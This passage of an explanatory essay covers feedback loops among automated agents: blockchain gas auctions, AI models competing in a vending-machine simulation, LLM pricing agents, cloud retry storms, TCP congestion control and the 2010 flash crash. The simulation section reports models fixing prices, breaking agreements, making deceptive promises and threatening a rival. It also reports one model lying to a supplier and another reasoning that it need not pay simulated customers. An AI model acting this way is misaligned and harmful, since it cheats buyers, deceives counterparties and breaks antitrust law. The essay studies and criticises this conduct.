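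Adadurov and colleagues recommend yet another set of rules. Their model predicts that when several bots value the same opportunity similarly, builders would earn more from an open ascending auction or a sealed second-price auction. Both raise the same revenue in the model, so a builder could choose the sealed auction to keep bids private and still earn more. The estimated gain is 3.3 to 32 percent, depending on how many bots compete and how closely their valuations agree.

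An Ethereum upgrade called Glamsterdam will write the separation between validators and builders into the protocol, according to Chowdhary's *Glamsterdam Enshrines Proposer-Builder Separation* (2026). Developers have scheduled it for a test network on 15 December 2026 but have not yet set a date for the main one, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026).

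### Shortening the auction

Priority gas auctions still occur on Base, a network built on Ethereum that processes transactions separately. In July 2025, Base split its single two-second auction into ten auctions of 200 milliseconds each. In *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition*, Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili (2026) compared 3,032 competing bots with 8,053 similarly active accounts that did not compete for position. Between June and August, the bots' fees fell by 59 percent of their earlier average relative to the comparison group. A bot no longer had to outbid everyone in a two-second block to get an early place, and each opportunity was worth less because prices had less time to drift apart.

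The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. Anchuri and colleagues selected the bots partly by their high bids, and unusually high bids tend to come down even without a change. When they selected the bots using only bids from before the change, the estimated fall was about a third smaller.

These auctions resemble a dollar auction much less than the Free Coin contest did. In August 2025, 78 percent of the opportunities attracted only one of the bots in the study, and the median loser paid 15 percent of the winner's fee. Anchuri and colleagues model each contest as a single round of sealed bids, with no time to respond to a rival's bid. Speed matters more than counterbidding. In up to 2.7 percent of contested opportunities, weighted by value, a higher bid may have lost because it arrived later.

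Bots can also compete by sending extra transactions. Adadurov and colleagues cite evidence from other networks that bots often send many copies of the same trade rather than raise their bids. On Base, the share of failed transactions rose from 7.8 to 11.4 percent between June and August 2025, though Anchuri and colleagues could not establish that the shorter auctions caused the increase.

In September 2026, the community that governs Arbitrum One, another network built on Ethereum, voted to adopt priority gas auctions. The network had been using sealed second-price auctions to sell a head start in getting transactions processed. The new auctions will last 125 milliseconds, adjustable between 25 and 250. Anchuri and colleagues, who work at Offchain Labs, the company that develops Arbitrum, expect smaller benefits from shortening auctions further. One of their models predicts that cutting the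 length from 200 to 50 milliseconds would lower winning fees by less than 10 percent, while a simpler one predicts a fall of 33 to 68 percent.

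## Language models running rival shops: price wars and price fixing

Language models running rival shops can write to each other, unlike repricing programs and bidding bots, which could influence each other only through prices and bids. A model in a price war can therefore propose a truce. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI models, has seen this happen repeatedly in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which several models run competing vending machines for a year. The truces were usually agreements to fix prices, and some models broke the agreements they had made.

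### How the Arena works

The Arena is the competitive version of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which tests one model at a time. The model gets $500 and a vending machine, then negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers. Its score is its bank balance at the end of the simulated year. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site.

In the Arena, the machines stand at the same location, and the models can email one another, trade goods, send money and report a competitor for unfair behavior. The setup reveals that competitors are AI systems, but human pseudonyms hide which model runs which machine. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) explains that customers almost always pick the cheapest option.

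According to TechFeed's summary of a RuntimeWire article, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished first in the Arena in July 2026 with about $7,400. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had about $7,000, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had about $3,200. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) instead put Opus 5 first, with $11,182.

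Andon Labs' leaderboard shows that this figure is Opus 5's average from running a vending machine alone. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* lists broken agreements with rivals among the ways Opus 5 earned it, but Opus 5 had no rivals in those runs.

In September, Andon Labs ran four Arena games between GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7, and GPT-6 Sol won three. The table combines the balances in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) with the July figures for the two models whose solo scores are on the leaderboard.

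| Model | Arena round | Average balance alone | Balance in the Arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | $9,619 | about $7,400 | −23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | $11,182 | about $7,000 | −37% |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |
| Grok 4.7 | September | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |

### A price war, one cent at a time

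In July, all three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, according to a TechCrunch article that Reece (2026) quotes. To work out how a price war would go at that cost, suppose every customer buys from the cheapest machine, machines with equal prices share the customers equally, and all three start at $2.15.

| Price at all three machines | Profit per customer for each seller | Profit per customer for a seller that cuts its price by a cent |
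|---|---|---|
| $2.15 | 21.7 cents | 64 cents |
| $1.80 | 10 cents | 29 cents |
| $1.55 | 1.7 cents | 4 cents |
| $1.52 | 0.7 cents | 1 cent |
| $1.51 | 0.3 cents | 0 cents |

The profits are averages over every customer at the location, including those who buy elsewhere. At $2.15, a one-cent cut almost triples the seller's profit. Its rivals then sell nothing until they respond, so they match the new price or go a cent lower, and the sellers face the same choice again. A one-cent cut raises the seller's profit at every price down to $1.52. After 64 such cuts the price reaches $1.51, where another would leave no profit.

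Each cut makes sense if the other sellers keep their prices the same, an assumption also built into the repricing programs. Sellers can compare their prices with what they paid for the drinks, so this loop has a natural floor. But by the time prices reach it, the sellers have given up almost all of their profit.

A language model can notice that it is in a price war while competing in one. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) quotes reasoning from a June game in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote that it and a competitor called Owen were "getting squeezed by penny wars", and considered offering Owen a price-fixing agreement. Fable 5 had correctly identified the loop and the harm to both sellers. Earlier in the same run, it had written that price fixing was illegal and unethical, "even in a simulation".

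### Agreements made and broken

Some models had agreed on prices months earlier. According to the fan site Claude World, in February Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded all three of its competitors, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.

In May, Claude Opus 4.8 agreed to a competitor's plan and raised its main drink prices by about 34 percent. It first considered whether anyone would report it, then decided that the simulation's rules allowed price coordination. Andon Labs also found market allocation, in which sellers divide up a market instead of competing for it. When a seller at a machine called Eastport charged less than the agreed price, Opus 4.8 asked it to put its prices back up and threatened it with the loop the sellers had wanted to escape, warning that Eastport would "bleed out first" in a price war.

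The June round consisted of five games between Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 started every price-fixing agreement. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which may explain part of the difference, but a larger share of its emails was also about coordination. Fable 5 also planned to make one competitor depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices, which would stop the undercutting without an agreement between equals.

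The July round shows how fragile an agreement can be. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15, and promised that all three machines would sell out within a couple of days at a profit. Reece recounts that once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. The first row of the price-war table shows the incentive to undercut. Sellers earn much more from an agreement at $2.15 than from a price war, but the higher the agreed price, the more one seller gains by charging a cent less while the others keep to it.

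Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than the other two models, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, and some of its promises were false from the start. Andon Labs later reported that Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games.

Collusion does not seem to have made Opus 5 especially profitable. It earned 37 percent less in the Arena than alone, while its successor Opus 5.5, which never colluded, earned only 12 percent less. The comparison is rough because the two models faced different competitors. Still, an agreement that sellers keep breaking gives them little protection from a price war.

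The September games had no collusion. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected it about thirty times. In a solo run, however, it lied to a new supplier about what its previous distributor had charged, quoting prices about a fifth lower than those it had really paid.

### High prices without a promise

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested pricing agents that received market data instead of emails from their rivals. Their October study mostly uses a market where two sellers offer identical goods. The cheaper seller gets all the customers, and if their prices are equal, the sellers split the customers. Prices can go up to 0.36, the level that would maximize the sellers' combined profit, and anything up to about 0.13 counts as competitive.

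They compared two ways of using a language model. A *full-record agent* reads the recent price history, including its rival's prices, and sets a new price every period. A *summary agent* reads a digest of its own results and chooses a probability for each possible price. A program then draws prices from those probabilities. In the main version, the summary agent updates the probabilities only every 25 or 50 periods, which makes it much cheaper to run.

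When two full-record agents competed, prices stayed well above the competitive level, and buyers kept 15 percent of the total gains from trade. With two summary agents, prices fell quickly to near the bottom of the range, and buyers kept 95 percent.

To find out why, Bichler and colleagues changed the full-record agent one feature at a time in a second market, where the products differed somewhat, so a small price cut did not win every customer. Prices stayed high when the agent chose probabilities instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the record with a summary, cut the excess over the competitive price roughly in half. They ran each version only five times, and some results varied widely, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

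The agents' written notes changed in the same way. With a full record and visible rival prices, 96 to 99 percent of the notes discussed the rival, for example how to avoid a price war, compared with 3 to 6 percent with summaries and hidden prices. Full-record agents sometimes turned down a profitable price cut because they expected the rival to lower its prices in response. Overture's autobidder did not anticipate a rival's response in this way. The notes may not reveal what drives a model's choice, and Bichler and colleagues treat them as behavior to check against the prices.

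In one run, the full-record agent used a feedback loop to push prices up. Its rival was a simple program that raised its price one step after making a sale and lowered it one step after making none. From the third period, the agent charged the same price as the program. Equal prices split the customers, so the program made a sale every period and kept raising its price, and the agent followed. Both reached the price ceiling in period 21 and stayed there, without the agent having to propose anything.

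### When undercutting or resetting pays

A high price helps a competitor that stays just below it. Bichler and colleagues had summary agents compete with four standard learning programs, which adjust their prices based on past profits. Most such programs eventually reach competitive prices, but those that learn only from their own profits can take 100,000 to 10 million periods. Over the first 2,000 periods, the summary agents earned 71 to 72 percent of the two sellers' combined profit, mainly by charging less while the other program was still experimenting with high prices. Buyers also benefited, keeping 72 to 84 percent of the gains from trade.

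The advantage depends on a slow rival. One program used the full-record agent's prices to work out what every possible price would have earned. It priced one or two steps below the agent and earned 71 percent of the combined profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods the agent abandoned its high price, and both prices fell to about 0.19.

In other runs, agents kept restoring a high price after it collapsed, much like the "resetting" strategies that repricing companies sell. Bichler and colleagues paired a full-record agent with a summary agent that updated every period and couldn't see its rival's prices. The full-record agent raised its price to the top of the range. The summary agent found that it could sell at higher prices too, and raised its own price while staying below its rival's. The full-record agent then briefly undercut it to win back customers before returning to the top.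 This cycle kept the average price at 0.26, about twice the competitive level.

The summary agent earned 71 percent of the combined profit in the last 100 periods because it usually had the lower price, even though the full-record agent did the resetting. When the summary agent could see its rival's prices, the cycle disappeared. The full-record agent stayed at the ceiling, while the summary agent matched it two thirds of the time and went one step lower the rest of the time, earning 66 percent of the profit. Resetting worked much better against a program that always undercut the last price it saw. The full-record agent captured most of the profit there because the program's response was so predictable.

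Adding sellers did not reliably lower prices. Prices repeatedly collapsed and reset in the market with three full-record agents, while four such agents settled at the price ceiling from period 74 and shared the profit equally. Each of the mixed and larger markets was run only once, so these outcomes are possible, but the results don't show how common they are.

### Do the simulations exaggerate collusion?

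The Arena may well make collusion look more common than it would be in a real business. Its instructions tell each model to do whatever it takes to maximize its bank balance, which is the only thing scored. The models also often recognize that they are in a simulation, and a person who bluffs in a board game isn't necessarily dishonest at work. Fable 5 reasoned that it didn't have to pay customers because they were only part of the simulation. Opus 4.8 noted that the simulation let it message competitors, and took this as permission to coordinate prices.

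But the instructions can't fully explain the behavior, because models responded to the same game very differently. GPT-5.5 turned down every invitation in June and still finished ahead of Fable 5, which had proposed all the agreements. Opus 5.5 refused about thirty times, two months after Opus 5 had repeatedly joined cartels. Maximizing profit is also a goal that many real sellers would give a pricing agent.

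Part of the same objection applies to the high prices in the October study, because its full-record agents also had instructions that stressed profit. But prices fell substantially when Bichler and colleagues changed only what such an agent could see, which weakens the objection a little. An owner who never mentions collusion can make high prices more or less likely through an ordinary technical choice like this one.

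Knowing they are in a simulation could also make models behave better than they would in a real business. In one case, Opus 4.8 decided against colluding because it was risky and "probably against the rules", and Andon Labs concluded that it refused more from fear of consequences than from ethics. An agent with that motive might collude more readily where it expects nobody to check. We think the Arena is good evidence that some models will fix prices when they have a reason and an opportunity, but poor evidence of how often they would do it in a real market.

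### Who benefits from the loop

When the two booksellers' programs drove a textbook's price to $23.7 million, stopping them would have hurt nobody. But buyers gain from a price war. If the price of a drink falls from $2.15 to $1.51, each customer saves 64 cents, nearly all of it out of the sellers' profit. Agreeing on a minimum price is de-escalation for the sellers, since it breaks a loop that is costing them money, but for everyone else it is a cartel. In the United States, competitors who agree on a minimum price break the Sherman Act, the main antitrust law, even if one of them cheats the next day.

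An agent could therefore recognize the loop correctly and still respond in the wrong way. Fable 5 correctly diagnosed the penny wars, and that diagnosis led it directly to the idea of fixing prices. An agent could learn to collude if it is taught to treat every loop as a fault to repair, or if it learns in such an arena with profit as its only reward. An agent also needs to ask who benefits from the loop and who would lose if it ended.

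A seller can get out of a price war without a competitor's consent by refusing to price below its own cost, finding a cheaper supplier, or stocking something the other machines don't have. All of these leave buyers free to take a better offer elsewhere.

The harder case is a seller that decides not to undercut its rival because it expects the rival to respond. Antitrust law generally doesn't prohibit this if the seller decides independently, and Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" for their results because of its legal meaning. Yet their full-record agents reasoned this way, and buyers did almost as badly as under a successful cartel. A rule against discussing prices with competitors would have stopped the $2.15 agreement but would not have affected those agents.

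## Retry storms in cloud services

In a retry storm, repeated requests keep a service too busy to answer any of them in time. Customers get errors, and the company running the service pays for computing that achieves nothing. Unlike a price war, which benefits buyers, a retry storm benefits nobody, so ending the loop is clearly right. Since the 1980s, engineers have developed several ways to do this that require no agreement between the parties.

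### Why programs retry

A cloud service runs in a company's data centers and answers requests from other programs, called clients. An open request ties up memory and a connection, so a client sets a timeout, the longest it will wait for an answer. If no answer arrives in that time, the client often sends the same request again. Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* explains that this usually works because failures in large systems tend to affect only a small share of requests or last only a moment.

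The same guide calls retries "selfish" because a client that retries takes up more of the server's time to improve its own chances. This does little harm when failures are rare, but when requests fail because the server is overloaded, every retry makes the overload worse. The client can't easily detect overload, because a missing answer looks the same whether the network lost the request, a machine crashed, or the request is still in a queue.

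Amazon's engineers choose a timeout by deciding what rate of false timeouts they will accept. If they accept 0.1 percent, they set the timeout at the response time that 99.9 percent of requests stay within. But if nearly all responses take about the same time, a small slowdown can push most of them past the timeout, and all the clients start retrying together. Their guide recommends adding some extra time to the timeout in such cases.

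Retries also multiply when services call other services. Suppose a customer's request passes through five layers of software before it reaches a database, and each layer tries three times before giving up. If the database starts failing, that one request can become 3⁵ = 243 requests to the database. Each layer is behaving normally, and none has a record of the total. Amazon usually retries at only one layer.

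### How a storm outlasts the surge

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. A service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Some background work temporarily cuts its capacity to 600, requests start timing out, and retries double the load to 1,400. When the background work ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the service stays overloaded because retries keep the load above that.

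Farahbakhsh and colleagues simulated a retry storm in which a server can process 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Clients resend each request every four steps until it is answered. The server keeps new requests and retries in a single queue and processes them in order of arrival.

The server normally has room for 5 extra requests per step. If B requests are waiting and each is resent every four steps, B/4 retries arrive per step, which exceeds the spare capacity when B is above 20. This tipping point is a rough estimate, but Farahbakhsh and colleagues suggest the same product, spare capacity times retry interval, as a cutoff for a healthy number of waiting requests.

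The estimate is best read as a minimum. An extra 20 requests in the queue delay a new one by less than a step, so the server answers it long before the client would resend it. The server handles 35 requests per step, so the queue has to reach about 140 before new requests wait four steps and clients resend them. If the load doubles to 60 requests per step for three steps, the queue grows to 75, the longest wait is about two steps, and the server clears the queue in another 15 steps. If the surge lasts six steps, the queue reaches 150 and clients start resending almost everything.

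From then on, the retries add to the queue. They also waste capacity, because the server processes retries of requests it has already answered. The table gives a rough estimate of the effect, assuming that the queue contains the same mix of requests as the incoming traffic.

| Retries sent for each request | Requests arriving per step | New requests answered per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
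| 1 | 60 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 90 | 11.7 |
| 3 | 120 | 8.8 |

With even one retry per request, the server answers fewer new requests than arrive. The wait grows, so clients send still more retries.

The simulation produced both outcomes. After a safe surge, the disruption soon passed, and the server briefly answered more requests than usual because more were coming in. An unsafe surge caused a runaway that could not have been predicted from the normal load. Waiting requests kept piling up and the number of useful answers collapsed, even though the clients were again making only 30 new requests per step.

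Limiting retries doesn't necessarily prevent a storm. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that handles an average of 10 requests a second and receives 9.5. Clients time out after 9 seconds and retry at most three times. A surge to 20 requests a second, lasting 200 seconds, filled the queue to about 100 requests. The queue was still full 600 seconds after the surge ended. Without retries, the spare capacity of half a request per second would have emptied it in about 200 seconds.

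Alvaro and colleagues also developed a way to predict this behavior. They track the number of requests at the server and the number waiting to be retried, and calculate how both are most likely to change from any starting point. When the queue is short, both numbers tend to fall. When it reaches about 65 requests, many requests start timing out, and both numbers tend to rise. In this model, a full queue eventually empties when few requests happen to arrive for a while, but the expected time for this to happen rises steeply if the queue has room for more than about 75 requests.

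This separates a metastable failure from ordinary overload. A server that receives more requests than it can handle always ends up with a full queue, and one with ample capacity always recovers. At loads in between, a server tends to stay either busy but working or completely stuck until a large disturbance moves it from one state to the other. With the other settings unchanged, Alvaro and colleagues found this behavior at normal loads between about 9 and 10.5 requests a second.

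Their method also shows how strong a remedy has to be. Cutting the load from 9.5 to 8 requests a second, by rejecting about one request in six, lets the queue clear quickly. Limiting the queue's length also helps because requests can't wait long enough to time out, but the server then has to reject more of them during an ordinary surge. The model works with averages, and Alvaro and colleagues had to adjust it to match short simulations before its predictions were accurate. But it maps a system's behavior in milliseconds, while load-testing a real service can take a day or more.

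### The Amazon outage of October 2025

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had a long outage in its Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how the outage began at 11:48 pm Pacific time, when other programs could no longer find DynamoDB, a database on which many AWS services depend. Two copies of a program that maintains the database's network addresses had interfered with each other. One was running late and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old set as out of date, which left no addresses. Engineers restored them by 2:25 am.

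By then a second problem had developed in DropletWorkflow Manager, which manages the physical servers that run customers' virtual machines. It holds a lease on each server, which it maintains by checking the server every few minutes. These checks need DynamoDB, so they failed during the outage and the leases gradually expired. Virtual machines already running were unaffected, but AWS could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

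When DynamoDB came back, the manager began setting up new leases across the whole region. There were so many that its attempts timed out before they finished. It put each failed attempt back in the queue, which made the queue longer and the next attempts slower. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". The database outage that started the problem was over, but the manager's backlog was now enough to keep the attempts failing.

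The engineers had no established procedure for this situation, and they tried several remedies. At 4:14 am, when the manager had been stuck for almost two hours, they limited incoming work and began restarting some of its machines. The restarts emptied the queues, so new attempts finished in time, and by 5:28 am every server had a lease again.

The loop seems to have run mainly through the manager's own timeouts and queue, since AWS's summary does not describe the servers as reacting to the manager in a way that made things worse. An agent that looked only for another system driving the loop would therefore have missed it. But the manager's records contained a useful sign, because it was attempting an enormous number of leases and completing hardly any.

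The limit on incoming work helped break the loop, but customers who tried to start virtual machines got "request limit exceeded" errors, and engineers did not fully remove such limits until 1:50 pm. The recovery also caused a backlog between 6:21 and 10:36 am in another system, which had to send network settings to all the new virtual machines.

That delay disrupted the health checks on AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines. The checking system added new machines to the service before their network settings had arrived, so some healthy machines moved in and out of service as their checks alternately failed and passed. This switching overloaded the checking system, which delayed its checks and triggered an automatic safeguard that took more capacity out of service. Engineers turned the safeguard off at 9:36 am, and the healthy machines returned to service.

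Late network settings can explain the first flips without a feedback loop. The overload that followed looks more like a feedback loop, since the checks' results added to the checking system's work and made it less reliable. Other automation then responded to the failed checks. Some of the machines behind Lambda, AWS's service for running small programs, were shut down automatically while AWS was struggling to start replacements. A similar failure had occurred on the gaming platform, where the cluster manager put overloaded workers to sleep faster than it could wake new ones.

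AWS plans to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. A false alarm would then do less damage, though the checks would be no more accurate. AWS will also adjust its limits on incoming work according to queue length, and it is building tests for lease recovery.

### Google's "herd effect" and the earlier record

Four months earlier, on 12 June 2025, a faulty policy update crashed a program that checks requests to Google's cloud services. The crash hit every region because Google's systems copied the update worldwide within seconds. Engineers switched off the faulty code within 40 minutes, according to Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reproduced in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). But in some larger regions, so many copies of the program restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read from, which Google calls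 a "herd effect". The program lacked randomized backoff, which would have spread out the restarts. Full recovery in one region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

It is less clear that this was a feedback loop. The same crash made all the copies restart together, and the report does not say that the overloaded database made them crash or restart again. Random delays would have helped either way. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, suspects that missing backoff is hard to catch in testing because systems are rarely in recovery and behave differently when they are.

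Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for failures of this kind in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, and observed that they are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict. Huang and colleagues then searched hundreds of public incident reports for examples. Their survey is dated, since the latest outage it lists is from December 2021, but it is still a useful record of how these failures start and end.

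Huang and colleagues studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations and found that such failures accounted for at least 4 of AWS's 15 major outages in the preceding decade. Retries sustained more than half of the publicly reported cases. The outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. About 45 percent of the triggers were engineers' errors or hidden bugs, and about 35 percent were surges in load. In more than 55 percent of cases, engineers reduced the load directly, for example by rejecting requests.

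These figures do not show how common metastable failures are among all outages, because companies mostly publish reports on serious incidents. Huang and colleagues also had to use their judgment where a report was vague, so some of the cases they count are only plausible examples.

They also explain why companies run systems that can fail this way. Suppose a database can handle 300 requests a second, and a cache, which stores recent answers, handles 90 percent of requests. The service as a whole can then handle 3,000 requests a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database gets ten times what it can handle. A company could avoid this risk by accepting only 300 requests a second, but it would give up most of the benefit of the cache.

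### Waiting longer, at random

The usual first remedy is exponential backoff, in which a client waits, for example, one second before its first retry, then two, four and eight. Longer waits mean fewer retries per second, which lowers the loop gain. Exponential backoff eliminated the storm in the simulation by Farahbakhsh and colleagues. The earlier estimate shows roughly why. If the interval grows from 4 steps to 64, retries fill the spare capacity of 5 per step when 320 requests are waiting, instead of 20.

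Most programs cap the wait, because doubling soon produces very long delays. During a long outage, all the clients eventually retry at the capped rate. Amazon's engineers almost always limit the number of attempts as well.

Backoff also needs a random element, called jitter. If a thousand clients fail together and each waits exactly four seconds, they will retry together and overload the server again. Random waits spread the retries out. Amazon also adds jitter to scheduled jobs, but each machine uses the same delay every time. If several jobs collide, they collide in a regular pattern, which makes it easier for an engineer to find the cause.

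Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer who helped popularize jitter, argues in *What is Backoff For?* (2022) that backoff helps in the long term only if it reduces the total amount of work. It does this when a fixed group of programs each finish one request before starting the next, because programs that wait longer between attempts also start fewer new requests. But if a million people each visit a website once a day, one visitor's wait doesn't delay the others, who find out that the site is overloaded only after sending their first request. Backoff then postpones the retries without reducing their number. In Brooker's simulation of a long overload with a very large number of clients, backoff had almost no effect on the extra traffic.

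This is consistent with the result from Farahbakhsh and colleagues. In their simulation, normal demand is below capacity after the surge, so the server can catch up if the retries come later. Brooker discusses continuing overload, which leaves no quieter period for the retries.

### Retry budgets and circuit breakers

A retry budget limits the number of retries as well as their timing. *Modeling Token Buckets in PlusCal and TLA+* (2026) describes the common version, called a token bucket. A client can always send a new request, but each retry uses tokens from its bucket, and each success adds a fraction of a token. If a success adds a tenth of a token and a retry uses one, then once the initial supply is gone, the client can send at most one retry for every ten successes.

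For the server with 35 units of capacity, this budget would allow at most 3 retries per step when all 30 new requests succeed, which fits within the spare 5. The budget allows fewer retries as successes fall, whereas in a storm more failures bring more retries. A budget of one retry for every five successes would allow 6 per step, one more than the spare capacity. The right budget therefore depends on the server's spare capacity, which clients usually don't know.

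In 2016, AWS built token buckets into the software libraries its customers use. According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, the default setting now combines a retry quota with exponential backoff and jitter. A client using this setting only has to track how often its own requests succeed, without working out whether it is in a loop.

A circuit breaker acts more abruptly, stopping a client from sending requests for a while when its failure rate passes a threshold. This removes load quickly, but if only part of the service has failed, it also cuts the client off from the part that still works. *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (Brooker, 2022) describes a breaker that blocks only retries and lets new requests through.

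Brooker compared this breaker with a token bucket in a simulation, dividing the same total traffic among 10, 100 or 1,000 clients. With many clients, each sent too few requests to estimate the failure rate well. The breakers then tripped too early, so clients skipped retries that would have done no harm. The token buckets started full and didn't empty fast enough, so clients kept retrying almost as if they had no limit. Clients could share their data, but having them find and communicate with one another would make the system much more complicated.

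The simulated service failed at a fixed rate however many requests it received, so the experiment had no feedback loop. It is good evidence of how badly a small client can misjudge a service's condition, but it doesn't test which method would stop a retry storm. Brooker prefers the token bucket partly because it adjusts gradually, while a circuit breaker may keep switching between retrying and not retrying. Amazon's guide similarly objects that ordinary circuit breakers give the system a second way of behaving that is hard to test, and that they can make recovery much slower.

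### Answering new requests first

The server can also end a storm. Farahbakhsh and colleagues suggest that it keep new requests and retries in separate queues and process the new requests first. All 30 new requests then get an answer right away, so none of them time out and produce more retries. The server uses the remaining 5 units of capacity to work through the queued retries. The backlog shrinks without any client having to wait longer before retrying.

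Farahbakhsh and colleagues consider this better than backoff for that reason. It works only if new requests alone fit within the server's capacity and the server can recognize retries. A client that labeled its retries as new requests would get faster service and bring the problem back.

If new requests alone exceed a server's capacity, the server has to reject some of them. Rejection helps only if it takes little work. According to Google's *Handling Overload*, when a request needs just a quick lookup in memory, rejecting it takes almost as much work as answering it. A server can then use up its capacity on rejections, so it is better for clients to hold requests back.

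### How the internet avoids congestion collapse

The best-known solution to this kind of problem predates cloud services. In October 1986, parts of the internet began to collapse under their own traffic. The data rate between two sites in Berkeley, a few hundred yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Computers send data in small packets, and when too many arrive at a point in the network, the queue there overflows and some are dropped. The senders were resending lost packets so aggressively that they kept the queues full.

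Van Jacobson's *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988) describes the remedy, a set of changes to TCP, the software most computers use to send data reliably. Each sender limits how many packets it has in transit. While packets arrive, it raises this limit by about one packet per round trip. When it loses a packet, it halves the limit. If it must resend the same packet repeatedly, it also doubles its wait after each attempt.

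The senders don't communicate with one another and have no count of how many others there are, so each must detect congestion from its own lost packets. Jacobson reasoned that packets were rarely damaged in transit on most routes, so a loss almost always meant that a queue had overflowed, usually because others were using the same route. A sender might also have filled the queue by itself, but it doesn't need to distinguish the two cases because slowing down is the right response to both.

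The rule also leads to fair shares. Suppose two senders use a route that can carry 100 packets per round trip. One sends 80 and the other 20, and both lose a packet whenever the total goes above 100.

| Stage | First sender | Second sender | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Both halve | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Both add 25, one at a time | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| Both halve | 32.5 | 17.5 | 15 |
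| Both add 25, one at a time | 57.5 | 42.5 | 15 |

Halving both rates also halves the difference between them, and adding the same amount to each leaves the difference unchanged, so the rates move closer together with every round. The total keeps rising and falling between 50 and 100, in the same sawtooth pattern as the bids at Overture. This cycle is useful because the senders repeatedly test the limit and so detect when capacity becomes free.

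Brooker notes that backoff works for TCP because there are relatively few senders and slowing them down reduces the total work. A computer sending a large file limits how many packets are in transit and holds back the rest until earlier ones get through, so it is much more like Brooker's fixed group of programs than like a million separate visitors to a website.

Treating packet loss as a sign of congestion produces false alarms on wireless links, where interference can destroy packets even when the route is nearly empty. The sender then slows down unnecessarily, but it soon speeds up again, so the mistake does little harm. More seriously, the rule relies on other senders following it too, because one that ignores losses takes capacity from those that slow down. TCP senders can usually accept that risk because slowing down only delays their data, whereas a bot that holds back in an auction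 may win nothing.

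## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, was down about 1,000 points at its lowest. The episode is known as the flash crash.

A program selling on behalf of a mutual fund played a central part in the crash. It sold faster when trading got busier, and trading was busier partly because of its own sales. A TCP sender also adjusts its speed to conditions on a system it shares with others, but it slows down when the network gets congested.

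### Futures, liquidity and fast traders

The program was selling E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. Each contract is worth $50 times the index, which came to about $55,000 at the time. An investor who owns many shares and fears a fall can sell E-minis as a hedge. If share prices drop, the gain on the futures makes up for the loss on the shares. All E-minis trade on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

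A market is liquid if people can trade large amounts without moving the price much. One measure of liquidity is the number of buy and sell orders waiting at the exchange. Trading volume is the number of contracts that change hands. If two traders sell one contract back and forth a hundred times, the volume is 100, but there are no more buy orders waiting for a new seller than before.

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and resell very quickly and hold little at once. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) examined every E-mini trade during regular hours from 3 to 6 May and classified 16 of the more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. These 16 accounts made 34 percent of the trading volume on the three days before the crash, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts at any time during the four days.

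### An order to sell 75,000 contracts

The staffs of two US regulators, the CFTC for futures and the SEC for shares, published a joint report on the crash in September 2010. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarizes it in detail. The day had started badly because investors feared that a European government would default. By 2:30 pm in New York, the Dow was down about 2.5 percent. Buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion.

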